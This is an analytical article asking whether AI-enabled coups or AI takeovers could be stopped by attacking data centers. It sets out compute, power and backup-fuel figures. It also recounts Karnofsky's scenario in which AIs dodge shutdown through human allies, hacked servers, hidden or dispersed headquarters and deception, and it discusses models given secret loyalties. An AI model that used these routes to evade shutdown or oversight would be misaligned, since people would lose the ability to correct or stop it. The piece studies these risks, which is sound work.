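# Can AI-dependent power seekers be stopped by seizing, cutting off or destroying their data centers?

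## The argument that AI power rests on buildings that can be shut down

The most capable AI models run on many thousands of specialised chips in data centers, large industrial buildings that need constant cooling and a great deal of electricity. Some researchers on AI risk worry that a person or small group could one day use such models to take control of a state, because AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and clerks earlier usurpers needed. One objection is that anyone whose power depends on AI also seems to depend on whoever can reach its data centers, since soldiers can occupy them, a utility can cut off their electricity and an air force can bomb them.

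A power seeker here is a person or group that tries to take or keep control of a state by illegitimate means with the help of AI. The objection has four premises.

1. The power seeker's advantage needs AI that keeps running.
2. That AI needs large sites that are fixed and easy to find.
3. Someone opposed to the power seeker is able and willing to seize, cut off or destroy those sites.
4. The loss bites before the power seeker has won, and the power seeker cannot make it good in time.

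The argument's conclusion has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form is that nobody can seize power by relying on AI, because opponents will stop the AI during the attempt. The weaker form is that a takeover may succeed but the ruler cannot hold power this way, because a ruler whose police, censors and soldiers are machines can still lose the sites that run them. Opponents have only as long as the seizure lasts to prevent it, but they may have years to undo it if they survive the takeover and can still reach the sites. The ruler can use those years to find other ways to hold power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the strategy institute Forethought, separates the same two stages in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, saying that most of his research concerns seizing power and less of it the consolidation that follows.

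### Chips, models and the buildings that house them

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), suited to the arithmetic that AI models need. Training is the long computation that produces a model, in the form of a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model, which is called inference.

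A power seeker who already has a good enough model needs only inference, so "AI that keeps running" in premise 1 mainly means inference. Weights are also easy to copy. Bombing a data center destroys the machines in it, but a copy of the weights may survive elsewhere, and the power seeker would then need to find other machines to run it on.

Training the most advanced models takes massive clusters of specialised chips, vast amounts of electricity and elaborate cooling, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Training used to dominate the spending, but inference and continuing research now appear to account for a growing share. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives figures from a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory.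 A standard cabinet holds four AI servers with 32 graphics processors, which together perform about 128 petaFLOPS, or 128 million billion arithmetic operations a second. The researchers measure AI capability in zettaFLOPS, and a single zettaFLOPS takes some 7,800 of these cabinets, with 250,000 processors. That much hardware needs a large building that can remove the heat it produces.

Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects the new AI megacampuses to become high-value strategic targets, and Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon sites in 2026. A related thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), applies the same vulnerability to rivalry between states, arguing that they will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The forum post *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that frontier AI depends on large, reliable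 deliveries of electricity to particular places, and that a society may someday need to slow, interrupt or shut down large AI systems. The post acknowledges that this approach has limits, since many places can generate electricity and a data center can have its own supply.

### What an AI-enabled coup is, and who might attempt one

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person might be enough to stage one, even in an established democracy. They are describing AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say that the AI of April 2025 fell well short of this.

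Davidson describes two main types of ordinary coup in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). In a military coup, officers use the forces they command to displace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the courts, legislature and other checks one after another, as happened in Venezuela. A military coup needs surprisingly few troops. Forethought cites one in Ghana in 1981 that ten soldiers carried out. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid bloodshed. The plotters therefore need to make everyone in the armed forces expect the coup to succeed. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, occupy a few important buildings and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win even if most soldiers dislike the coup, as long as those soldiers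 don't know that the others dislike it too.

Still, the plotters and any later ruler need some people to act and many more to go along. This protects mature democracies fairly well, since soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove that protection. Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the law but actually serve one person. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to out-plan, out-hack or outgun everybody else. A general strike would also lose its force if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

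A plotter who replaces people with machines no longer has to fear that a battalion will refuse an order, but depends instead on the places where the machines' computing happens. The objection from buildings concerns this new dependence. Human supporters are spread over a whole country, whereas the machines that replace them are, according to this objection, concentrated in a small number of data centers.

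How well the claim holds up depends on who is seeking power. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. A slightly different division works better for determining who can shut down whose data centers.

A head of state has legal authority over much of the government, can press for military AI that obeys presidential orders, and normally commands the forces that would seize the data centers. Military officials are mostly in the same position, since they too would work through the state's troops and machines.

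The leaders of an AI company control the models and often the computers, and they may know better than anyone in government what the systems can do. They could order an AI workforce to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which might later control weapons. But at the outset they have no army, unlike the state they hope to take over.

An outside group holds no public office and controls no frontier AI company, so it has to rent or steal compute, or run copied weights on its own hardware. Forethought regards insiders as the greater danger, but the outside group belongs in the comparison because the owner of the machines it uses may be able to cut it off without soldiers.

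### An early exchange about unplugging the servers

Holden Karnofsky answered a version of this objection in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities, acting for themselves, have joined together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside their reasons and considers whether they could win.

His case begins by supposing that training the first such system takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever built the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, over a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces, including reserves. The figures are deliberately rough and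 assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036. They illustrate why a single training cluster might matter so much, and why someone would think of switching it off, because the copies exist only while servers run them.

Karnofsky partly agrees, saying that the possibility of shutdown would make things harder for the AIs. If their intentions became obvious to everyone, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are and drastically reduce the number of AIs. So the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Most of his reply lists ways they could get one.

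AIs could use persuasion, bribery or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would buy land and rent servers in their own names. The AIs' headquarters would then officially be human property, and the authorities might have great difficulty noticing anything wrong. The AIs could also exploit security holes in the company that runs them, so that servers that appear to be earning money for the company are actually working for the AIs. If they already operated many drones and other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory themselves or make a deal with a government to protect it.

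A headquarters could grow strong enough that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. It could also go underground or divide into many headquarters, some of them hidden on other people's hardware. Karnofsky adds that warning signs may not help much, because the AIs would mostly behave well until they saw a real chance of winning, and revolutions tend to pass quickly from quiet to open fighting. The AIs that humans relied on for help might also be part of the conspiracy.

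He also considers a world that has deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny share of its computing power. In that world, a single system might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find some human allies, earn money and rent more machines, while looking like an ordinary quantitative finance firm.

Most of this comes from an appendix that is explicitly speculative. The appendix is meant to show that a large and capable population of AIs would have many ways around a shutdown, and it does not estimate how likely any of them is to work.

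### Which replies carry over to human plotters

Human power seekers can acquire property more easily than AIs can. Karnofsky's AIs would have to get it through human allies, any of whom might expose them, by posing as ordinary customers online, or by finding people willing to sign a contract with an AI. A human is already a legal person. Davidson notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that people have formal permissions to set up organisations and procure military equipment, which AIs without human allies would struggle to match. The leaders of an AI company already have a headquarters, and a head of state has military bases. Only the outside group faces a problem similar to the AIs', and the story of the innocent-looking finance firm applies to it almost unchanged.

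Disguise also carries over, most naturally to company leaders. Davidson imagines one who secretly diverts 1 per cent of the compute that trained a system and uses it for plotting, which by his figures would equal the labour of a million capable people. Such a leader might need no human accomplices, who could become whistleblowers. A head of state has little need to hide the servers, because governments run large data centers openly, but would need to disguise their purpose. Davidson observes that leaders who dismantle democracies usually have a defensible reason ready for each step.

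Splitting the work across many sites or moving it underground is a matter of engineering, so if it works for AIs, it also works for people, with the same expense and loss of performance. Human plotters are easier to stop in one respect, because the police can arrest them. When copies of an AI model are seeking power, there is no single person whose removal would end the bid.

A power seeker's ability to deter intervention depends heavily on who they are. A head of state with nuclear weapons can deter it from the first day, at least when it comes from foreigners. Rob Wiblin, who conducts the 80,000 Hours interview, suggests that other countries might intervene quickly if they expected AI to make a new regime permanent. Davidson finds this one of the less convincing objections to his scenarios, because foreign governments rarely manage to reverse coups even in weak states without nuclear weapons,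 and the United States would be far harder to coerce. He accepts that they would have more reason to try in this case. Company leaders, by contrast, would have to build or capture a force before they could deter anyone, and would be vulnerable in the meantime.

The reply about a worldwide conspiracy of AIs applies least well to human power seekers. If alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) fails at one developer, it may well have failed at others for the same reasons, so their systems might collude. But Davidson argues that a plot to make one company's AI secretly loyal to a particular person gives little reason to suspect the same plot at a competitor, whose AI would probably refuse to join and could help to stop it. Opponents of a human power seeker can therefore expect to keep some trustworthy AI of their own, unless one developer is so far ahead that everybody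 depends on its systems.

Human plotters can also expect more human support than Karnofsky's AIs. In his scenario, once the AIs' aim is plain, almost everyone has a reason to want the servers off. A president or a famous company founder has admirers, party colleagues and people who owe them jobs, and many others will wait to see who wins. Singh's account of coups applies to an order to storm a data center as much as to an order to defend a palace, because in both cases each officer will consider what the other officers are going to do. A human power seeker also has to overcome only one state, rather than the combined forces of the world.

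### Where the replies meet the premises

Front companies, faked work and dispersal over many sites are all objections to premise 2, that the AI must sit in a few places that are easy to find. A secret underground headquarters is another. If everyone knows where the headquarters is but nobody can break in, it is an objection to premise 3, as are armed defence, deterrence and a deal with a friendly government. Deterrence makes opponents unwilling to strike, though they still can, and a divided public or a hesitant officer corps has the same effect. The suggestion that AIs would wait for their moment is an objection to premise 4, because opponents who see the danger only when fighting starts may be too late. The suggestion that surviving copies could rent or buy new machines is also an objection to premise 4.

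Karnofsky doesn't dispute premise 1, and he can't, because his plotters are themselves software and can't hold power without servers to run on. But a human power seeker could keep power without them. A president who used AI advice to win a large majority and fill the courts with loyalists would still have the majority and the judges after the data center shut down.

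## How much computing a bid for power needs

A power seeker who still needs AI can lose most of their machines and carry on if enough survive to do the task. Minimum compute is the least compute a power seeker needs to carry out a given part of the bid. If a task needs 1 per cent of a power seeker's accelerators, opponents must put more than 99 per cent of them out of action to stop it.

Tasks differ so much in the minimum compute they need that premise 1, the need for AI that keeps running, is of little use without estimates of that minimum.

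### Tokens, batches and a formula

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token of English averages about three-quarters of a word. An AI agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using software tools as it goes, and engineers measure its pace in tokens per second. Two lines of arithmetic then give the size of the installation:

accelerators needed = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per accelerator

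power = accelerators × kilowatts per accelerator, cooling included

Suppose an accelerator produces 1,000 tokens per second and draws 2 kW. A force of 10,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second (several times faster than people read), would produce 500,000 tokens per second, which requires 500 accelerators and 1 MW of power.

The 2 kW is a reasonable allowance. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. That is nearly 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent, counting power for the whole site.

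Throughput per accelerator is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many requests the hardware handles at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why. A model processes all the input tokens in a request in parallel, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each output token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which come to 500 GB for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. Doing that for one user would leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle, so operators group requests into a batch and use each fetch for every request in it.

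Epoch AI's example is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips handling B requests at a time, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds. The two happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. The rack writes about 109,000 tokens per second with 100 requests in the batch and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond that, the arithmetic is slower than moving the data, and a bigger batch makes each user wait longer without increasing the rack's output.

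Those are ideal figures. Epoch AI then allows for a technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, and fits the calculation to 111 measured runs. It estimates 400,000 tokens per second for the rack, or about 5,600 per chip.

A power seeker reduced to a few scattered machines, each running a few agents, would therefore probably get less work out of each surviving chip than the original data center did.

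### Ten thousand agents

Coding agents are the best-measured kind of AI agent. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replayed recorded sessions in which agents fix problems in public software, and raised the number of simultaneous agents until the hardware could no longer keep them at a set speed. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Agents read far more than they write. The firm's *AA-AgentPerf* gives an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request and a median output of about 150.

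NVIDIA reports that, at the slowest speed tested, one of its GB300 chips ran 57.5 such agents at once and one of its older H200s ran 1.4. (NVIDIA gives that speed as 30 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis' launch article gives it as 20.) So 10,000 agents need about 174 GB300s, which fit in three racks, or about 7,100 H200s.

Artificial Analysis's published figures are 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, so the whole force would need 0.16 MW on GB300s or 3.8 MW on H200s. Those figures include only the accelerators' power and leave out ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Allowing 2 kW per accelerator to cover these raises the totals to about 0.35 MW and 14 MW.

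The comparison somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, whereas Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up and warns that it may have more room for improvement. Each chip also runs fewer agents when the agents work faster. And a plotter might want a more capable model than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times the price of Kimi K2.6, and guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is margin, which suggests that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. If a more capable model needed more chips than DeepSeek V4 Pro by the same ratio, the force would still need fewer than 1,000 GB300s.

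None of these agents is the superhuman strategist or weapons designer that Forethought worries about. No such system exists, so nobody can measure its throughput. In its report, Forethought instead reasons from the human brain, which Joseph Carlsmith estimates performs between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Forethought expects the largest AI company to have about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second by 2030. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies.

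The same assumptions give an H100 about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. At the low end of the brain estimates, one H100 runs 80 copies, and 10,000 copies need 125 chips. At the high end, one copy needs 125 chips, and 10,000 copies need 1.25 million, well beyond what New Carlisle holds. Davidson and his co-authors think the low end is more plausible, given recent progress and because AI is likely to find further ways to reduce the computing needed. If they're wrong, premise 1 is much stronger for the kind of AI they fear than for the agents of 2026.

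### Reading a nation's messages

Mass surveillance needs more computing. Suppose a state processes 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words of messages, posts and transcribed calls, for each of 300 million people. That is 6 trillion tokens a day, or about 69 million per second. If each accelerator processes 1,000 tokens per second, the state needs about 70,000 accelerators and 140 MW to run them, roughly an eighth of New Carlisle's power.

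However, 1,000 tokens per second is a writing speed, and reading takes less computing because a chip can process many input tokens at once. In Epoch AI's example, a chip that writes 5,600 tokens per second also reads eight times as many, about 44,000. At those speeds, the whole job needs about 1,600 chips and 3 MW, and the state gets 2,500 tokens of notes on each person every day. Reading is slower for long documents: Epoch AI's worldwide totals for requests of 128,000 tokens imply about 18,500 tokens per second per chip, which raises the requirement to about 3,700 chips.

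A police state could use even less computing. Forethought mentions sending requests to smaller models wherever possible, and here a small model could scan everything and pass one message in a hundred to a better one. But the figure of 20,000 tokens covers only text, and interpreting video from street cameras would take far more.

Since the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any of its inputs gives a tenfold error in the answer.

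| Assumption | 10,000 agents | Reading for 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 500 accelerators, 1 MW | 70,000 accelerators, 140 MW |
| Ten times the work, or a tenth of the throughput | 5,000 accelerators, 10 MW | 700,000 accelerators, 1.4 GW |
| A tenth of the work, or ten times the throughput | 50 accelerators, 0.1 MW | 7,000 accelerators, 14 MW |
| Published throughput on recent NVIDIA chips | 174 accelerators, 0.35 MW | 1,600 accelerators, 3 MW |

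Errors can also compound. If the first case needs ten times as many agents and throughput is a tenth of the estimate, it grows to 50,000 accelerators and 100 MW. Still, for agents like today's, the hardware across most of the estimated range would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The surveillance case could need anything from a large server room to a site bigger than New Carlisle, depending mostly on how capable a model the state uses for each message.

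### The other tasks

Planning and advice need the least computing power. A handful of accelerators can run a staff of 100 AI agents, and the practical limit is having enough memory to hold the model. An interruption also does less damage to this work, because plans already made can still be used.

Mass persuasion takes relatively little computing. A campaign that wrote a personal message of 1,000 tokens every day to each of 30 million voters, after reading 8,000 tokens about each of them, would write about 347,000 tokens per second, which Epoch AI's single rack could supply. But more computing may not help much in getting people to read the messages, let alone believe them.

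A force of 10,000 agents is plausible for cyber operations, though the number needed depends on who is defending. Weapons research could use far more. At the benchmark's rate, a million agents would need about 17,400 GB300s and 35 MW, not counting simulations. The research would also need laboratories and factories, which opponents could attack separately, but a finished design remains useful after the computers that produced it are gone.

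Robots are the clearest case of AI that has to keep running in data centers, unless their onboard computers are good enough to control them alone. If 100,000 robots each needed 100 tokens per second, they would need 10,000 accelerators and 20 MW, assuming round figures of 1,000 tokens per second and 2 kW per accelerator. But robots in a fight need fast replies, so their requests can't wait to be processed in large batches. If this cut throughput tenfold, they would need 100,000 accelerators and 200 MW.

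Training a better model is the task that most clearly needs a giant site. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under Forethought's assumptions about the H100, that would require about 72,000 chips running for 100 days and drawing about 115 MW. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Losing the big sites would therefore hurt a power seeker who needs the next model much more than one who can use the current one.

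### What falling costs do to the minimum

The same work needs less hardware every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimate that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

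Costs fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (7- to 10-fold). The decline was fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye add that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

If the whole decline were a decline in compute, the 500 accelerators in the round-number case would shrink to 38 after one year and three after two. The 70,000 for surveillance would shrink to about 5,400 and then 410. (A few accelerators may be too few to hold the model, so the smallest of these numbers shouldn't be taken literally.)

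Prices depend on more than the amount of compute used, though. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down, and part of the later fall comes from better chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three.

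The threefold figure is more relevant for a power seeker who can't get new chips, because better algorithms can run on existing machines. At threefold a year, work that needs 500 accelerators now would need about 56 after two years, and work that needs 70,000 would need about 7,800. A power seeker who can still buy hardware does better. NVIDIA advertises that its Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on a coding-agent test at one particular speed.

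All of these trends make it cheaper to do what some model can already do, so they matter most for surveillance, propaganda and routine administration. *The Price of Progress* also finds that the cost of running frontier-level models keeps rising, so a plot that depends on having the best model in the world doesn't benefit in the same way.

### Absolute and relative advantage

Gains in computing efficiency also help the power seeker's opponents. Suppose a strike leaves the power seeker with 500 accelerators while its opponents hold 50,000. At 20 agents per accelerator, the power seeker can run 10,000 agents and its opponents can run a million. If both sides then become 13 times more efficient, those numbers rise to 130,000 and 13 million. The power seeker can do things it couldn't do before, but it is still outnumbered a hundred to one.

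The effect of more efficient AI depends on whether the power seeker's task is a contest against an opponent. Reading messages the state already collects is mostly not a contest, because citizens can do little to prevent it with their own AI. The same is true of running a tax office without clerks. These tasks require a fixed level of capability, which a smaller site can provide as AI becomes more efficient. Hacking, weapons design and robot warfare are contests, so the minimum computing needed depends on what the other side has, and it can rise even as each agent needs less.

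The researcher Lennart Heim and his interviewer Rob Wiblin make a version of this point in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. They expect more efficient algorithms to put powerful models in many hands eventually, and hope that governments and large companies will still have better ones to defend everybody else. This argument is persuasive when the threat is an outside group with a few racks of stolen or rented chips, but much less so when it is a head of state or the leaders of a top AI company, who may run the very government or company that was supposed to provide the defence.

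Who holds the remaining compute therefore matters a good deal. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top AI labs today, though this could change within a few years because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. The leaders of one company who sought power would face many other owners of AI chips. Foreign opponents of an American president would be in a weaker position, because 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

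Opponents also need capable models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. So opponents with enough chips could soon run models nearly as capable as a plotter's, unless progress is so fast that a four-month lead is decisive.

Even a large advantage in compute doesn't guarantee that the defenders win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. For example, an attacker chooses the moment and may need only one success, while a defender can monitor the network and design it to survive a breach. The defenders' accelerators may also be running ordinary workloads when the attack comes, under owners who have never planned to work together.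 The power seeker can also attack the data centers that house them.

The hundred-to-one example also assumed that both sides get the same improvements. Forethought worries that a leading project whose AI has overtaken human researchers would make much faster algorithmic progress than its rivals. If such a project became ten times more efficient and kept the method secret, its 500 surviving accelerators would run 100,000 agents while its opponents ran a million, and its agents might be better.

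## What keeps a data center running and how long it lasts when cut off

The biggest AI sites fit premise 2's description of data centers as large, fixed and easy to find. The computers at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee draw up to 1,246 MW and have the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI ranks the site first in the world on both measures. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, started in 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since then.

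Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI sites. Their computers can draw 15.7 GW, and cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. In September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent. Much of the increase comes from Epoch AI mapping more sites.

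The five largest sites have 28 per cent of the electrical capacity of all 99. If compute is proportional to electrical capacity, they hold an eighth of the world's AI compute or a little more. Closing all 86 sites in the September count would have left more than half of the world's AI compute running. But opponents of one power seeker have an easier job, because they only need to reach the machines that person can use.

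### What satellites can see

The rows of cooling equipment at a large AI site are hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity partly from satellite images of them.

Outsiders have learned a lot about Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building's opening from the coloured streaks that turning fan blades leave in the images, and in one case from the cars parked outside. It also reports that one of the site's three zones lacks the cooling that AI work would need. By August 2026 the site had 170 MW of computers, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

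In November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. That percentage matches the 104,000 H100-equivalents Epoch expects at Horinger by late December. The August figure comes to 5.5 per cent. Horinger's computers draw about 14 per cent as much power as Colossus 2's, a larger share than for computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

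Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, or for whom. Epoch AI needed company disclosures and reports of how full the server racks were as well as satellite images, and its images of Horinger are often months apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends such images as one of several methods for checking on AI development. Opponents who know where a company's data centers are may still not know which ones the plotters are using.

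Small installations are much harder to spot. On recent NVIDIA chips, 10,000 coding agents need about 0.35 MW, roughly the load of a large supermarket, whereas the smallest sites in Epoch AI's database draw tens of megawatts. Such an installation could also go unnoticed in an ordinary data center, and *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps 2,660 of these in the United States alone. So premise 2 holds for training frontier models and for the most demanding kinds of surveillance, but not for planning, propaganda or a modest force of agents.

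### When the grid fails

Finding a data center and cutting off its electricity doesn't stop it immediately. Reserve time is how long a site keeps running after it loses outside power or supplies. Replacement time is how long it takes to repair lost compute or obtain it elsewhere.

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines. Transformers lower the voltage in stages, and switchgear routes the current and isolates faults. An uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, sits between the grid and the computers and takes over almost instantly if the voltage drops. The batteries only have to last until the backup generators, which usually run on diesel, have started.

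Data centers' backup power had an unplanned test in 2024 in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them. On the evening of 10 July, demand suddenly dropped by about 1,500 MW after a fault on one transmission line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the utility had disconnected none of this load. The data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

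It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when data centers drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected from the grid after another line failed. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, calls it the largest such event in its history. For the data centers, though, this counts as a success. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility keeps computing when its backup takes over.

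These incidents are evidence that cutting the power line would not necessarily stop AI. Over a gigawatt of data centers ran on backup for hours, but the incidents don't show whether backup would last for days. A company may also install less backup at a site that only trains models, because an interruption there costs it less than it would cost a bank. The incidents also suggest that a utility could deliberately disconnect several gigawatts without bringing down the grid. In 2026, PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, even though it had no warning.

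### How long the fuel lasts

Ordinary data centers commonly store enough diesel for one to three days. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh of energy, and a generator converts roughly 40 per cent of that into electricity, or about 4 kWh. A site drawing 1 GW uses 24 million kWh a day, so running it on diesel would take about 6 million litres a day. If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, the site would need 200 deliveries a day, or about one every seven minutes. The site could not keep up those deliveries for long if the government opposing it controlled the roads.

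But the operator can make the fuel last longer by running fewer computers. Suppose the site has 12 million litres, enough for two days at full load, and the operator switches off 99 per cent of the computers. The rest would draw 10 MW, which takes 60,000 litres a day, so the fuel would last 200 days. Fixed loads such as pumps and lighting would shorten this, but even half that time is more than three months. At 2 kW per accelerator, 10 MW runs 5,000 accelerators, which could run more than 280,000 coding agents at the rate NVIDIA reports for its GB300 chip.

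How long the reserves last therefore depends on how much computing power the power seeker needs. One who needs the whole site, for instance to train a better model, has a few days, but one who needs only 1 per cent of it may have months, as long as nobody enters or damages the building. A few days may be enough. If seizing power takes 48 hours, a site with two days' diesel can run at full load the whole time.

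### Cooling, fibre, staff and spare parts

Chips packed this densely overheat within minutes if the cooling stops, so the backup generators have to run the pumps and fans as well as the computers. Some cooling systems also evaporate water, and a site that relies on them can run only until its tanks are empty if its supply is cut off. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Michigan utility authority suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months, and cites this as an example of friction between developers and local residents. Closed-loop designs, which recirculate their coolant, depend much less on outside water.

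Cutting the fibre-optic cables leaves the computers running, but nobody outside can use them. A training run could continue if its data is already on site. Agents and surveillance systems would be useless until the link came back, and robots that take instructions from the site would lose contact at once.

Text needs little capacity, however. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, and a token takes up about four bytes, together they produce 16 megabits a second, less than many household connections can carry. The text they read adds a good deal to that, and video needs much more. Still, a power seeker could restore the most important traffic long before restoring the full connection.

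A data center would decline slowly without new staff or spare parts. Much of the routine work is automated, so a skeleton crew could probably keep it running for some weeks, though failures would pile up. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and none could be replaced, 90 per cent would still work after one year and 81 per cent after two. A blockade on spare parts alone would therefore do little to weaken a power seeker who has more chips than they need. The staff may matter more because technicians who refuse to work for a usurper can also switch equipment off.

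### How long replacements take

Replacing a broken large power transformer can take years. US buyers waited about 50 weeks for one in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine reports that the energy consultancy's survey in the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives a similar average for July 2026, and three to five years for the biggest transformers. Analysts at the accounting firm PwC, cited by pv magazine (2026), say high-capacity units can take up to four years.

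The shortage will probably get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). In the same study, they attribute up to two-thirds of the gap to data centers and find that a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25 per cent (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

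Gas turbines are even scarcer. GE Vernova, a large American manufacturer, had a backlog of 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Some suppliers are also sold out of switchgear until after 2028. The Next Web adds that some of the backlog may come from buyers ordering the same equipment from several suppliers at once, so the backlog may overstate the real shortage.

Building a new site takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid work takes five to ten years, according to Song and colleagues. The time from planning to connection is two years in Mumbai, two and a half in Dallas, seven in Virginia and ten in Tokyo. The largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a developer with enough money and a free choice of location can build faster than is typical.

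These waiting times apply to customers in a queue, which a power seeker may be able to skip. A head of state could take a transformer meant for someone else, or move the surviving chips to a building that already has power. Company leaders can't requisition equipment, but they can pay more to get it sooner. Yury Dvorkin, lead author of the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that utilities already have to outbid data center developers who pay extra for speed. But if the government turns against the company, the company's suppliers will probably stop delivering. An outside group with a few racks doesn't need a large transformer.

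The waits for transformers, turbines and grid connections in the table below come from the surveys above. The other entries are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the site loses | How long it keeps running | How long replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | One to three days on stored diesel at full load, perhaps months at 1 per cent | Moments if the utility reconnects it, 5 to 10 years for a new large connection |
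| Main transformers | As for grid supply | 128 weeks on average, 3 to 5 years for the largest |
| Backup batteries | Indefinitely, until the next grid fault | Weeks to months |
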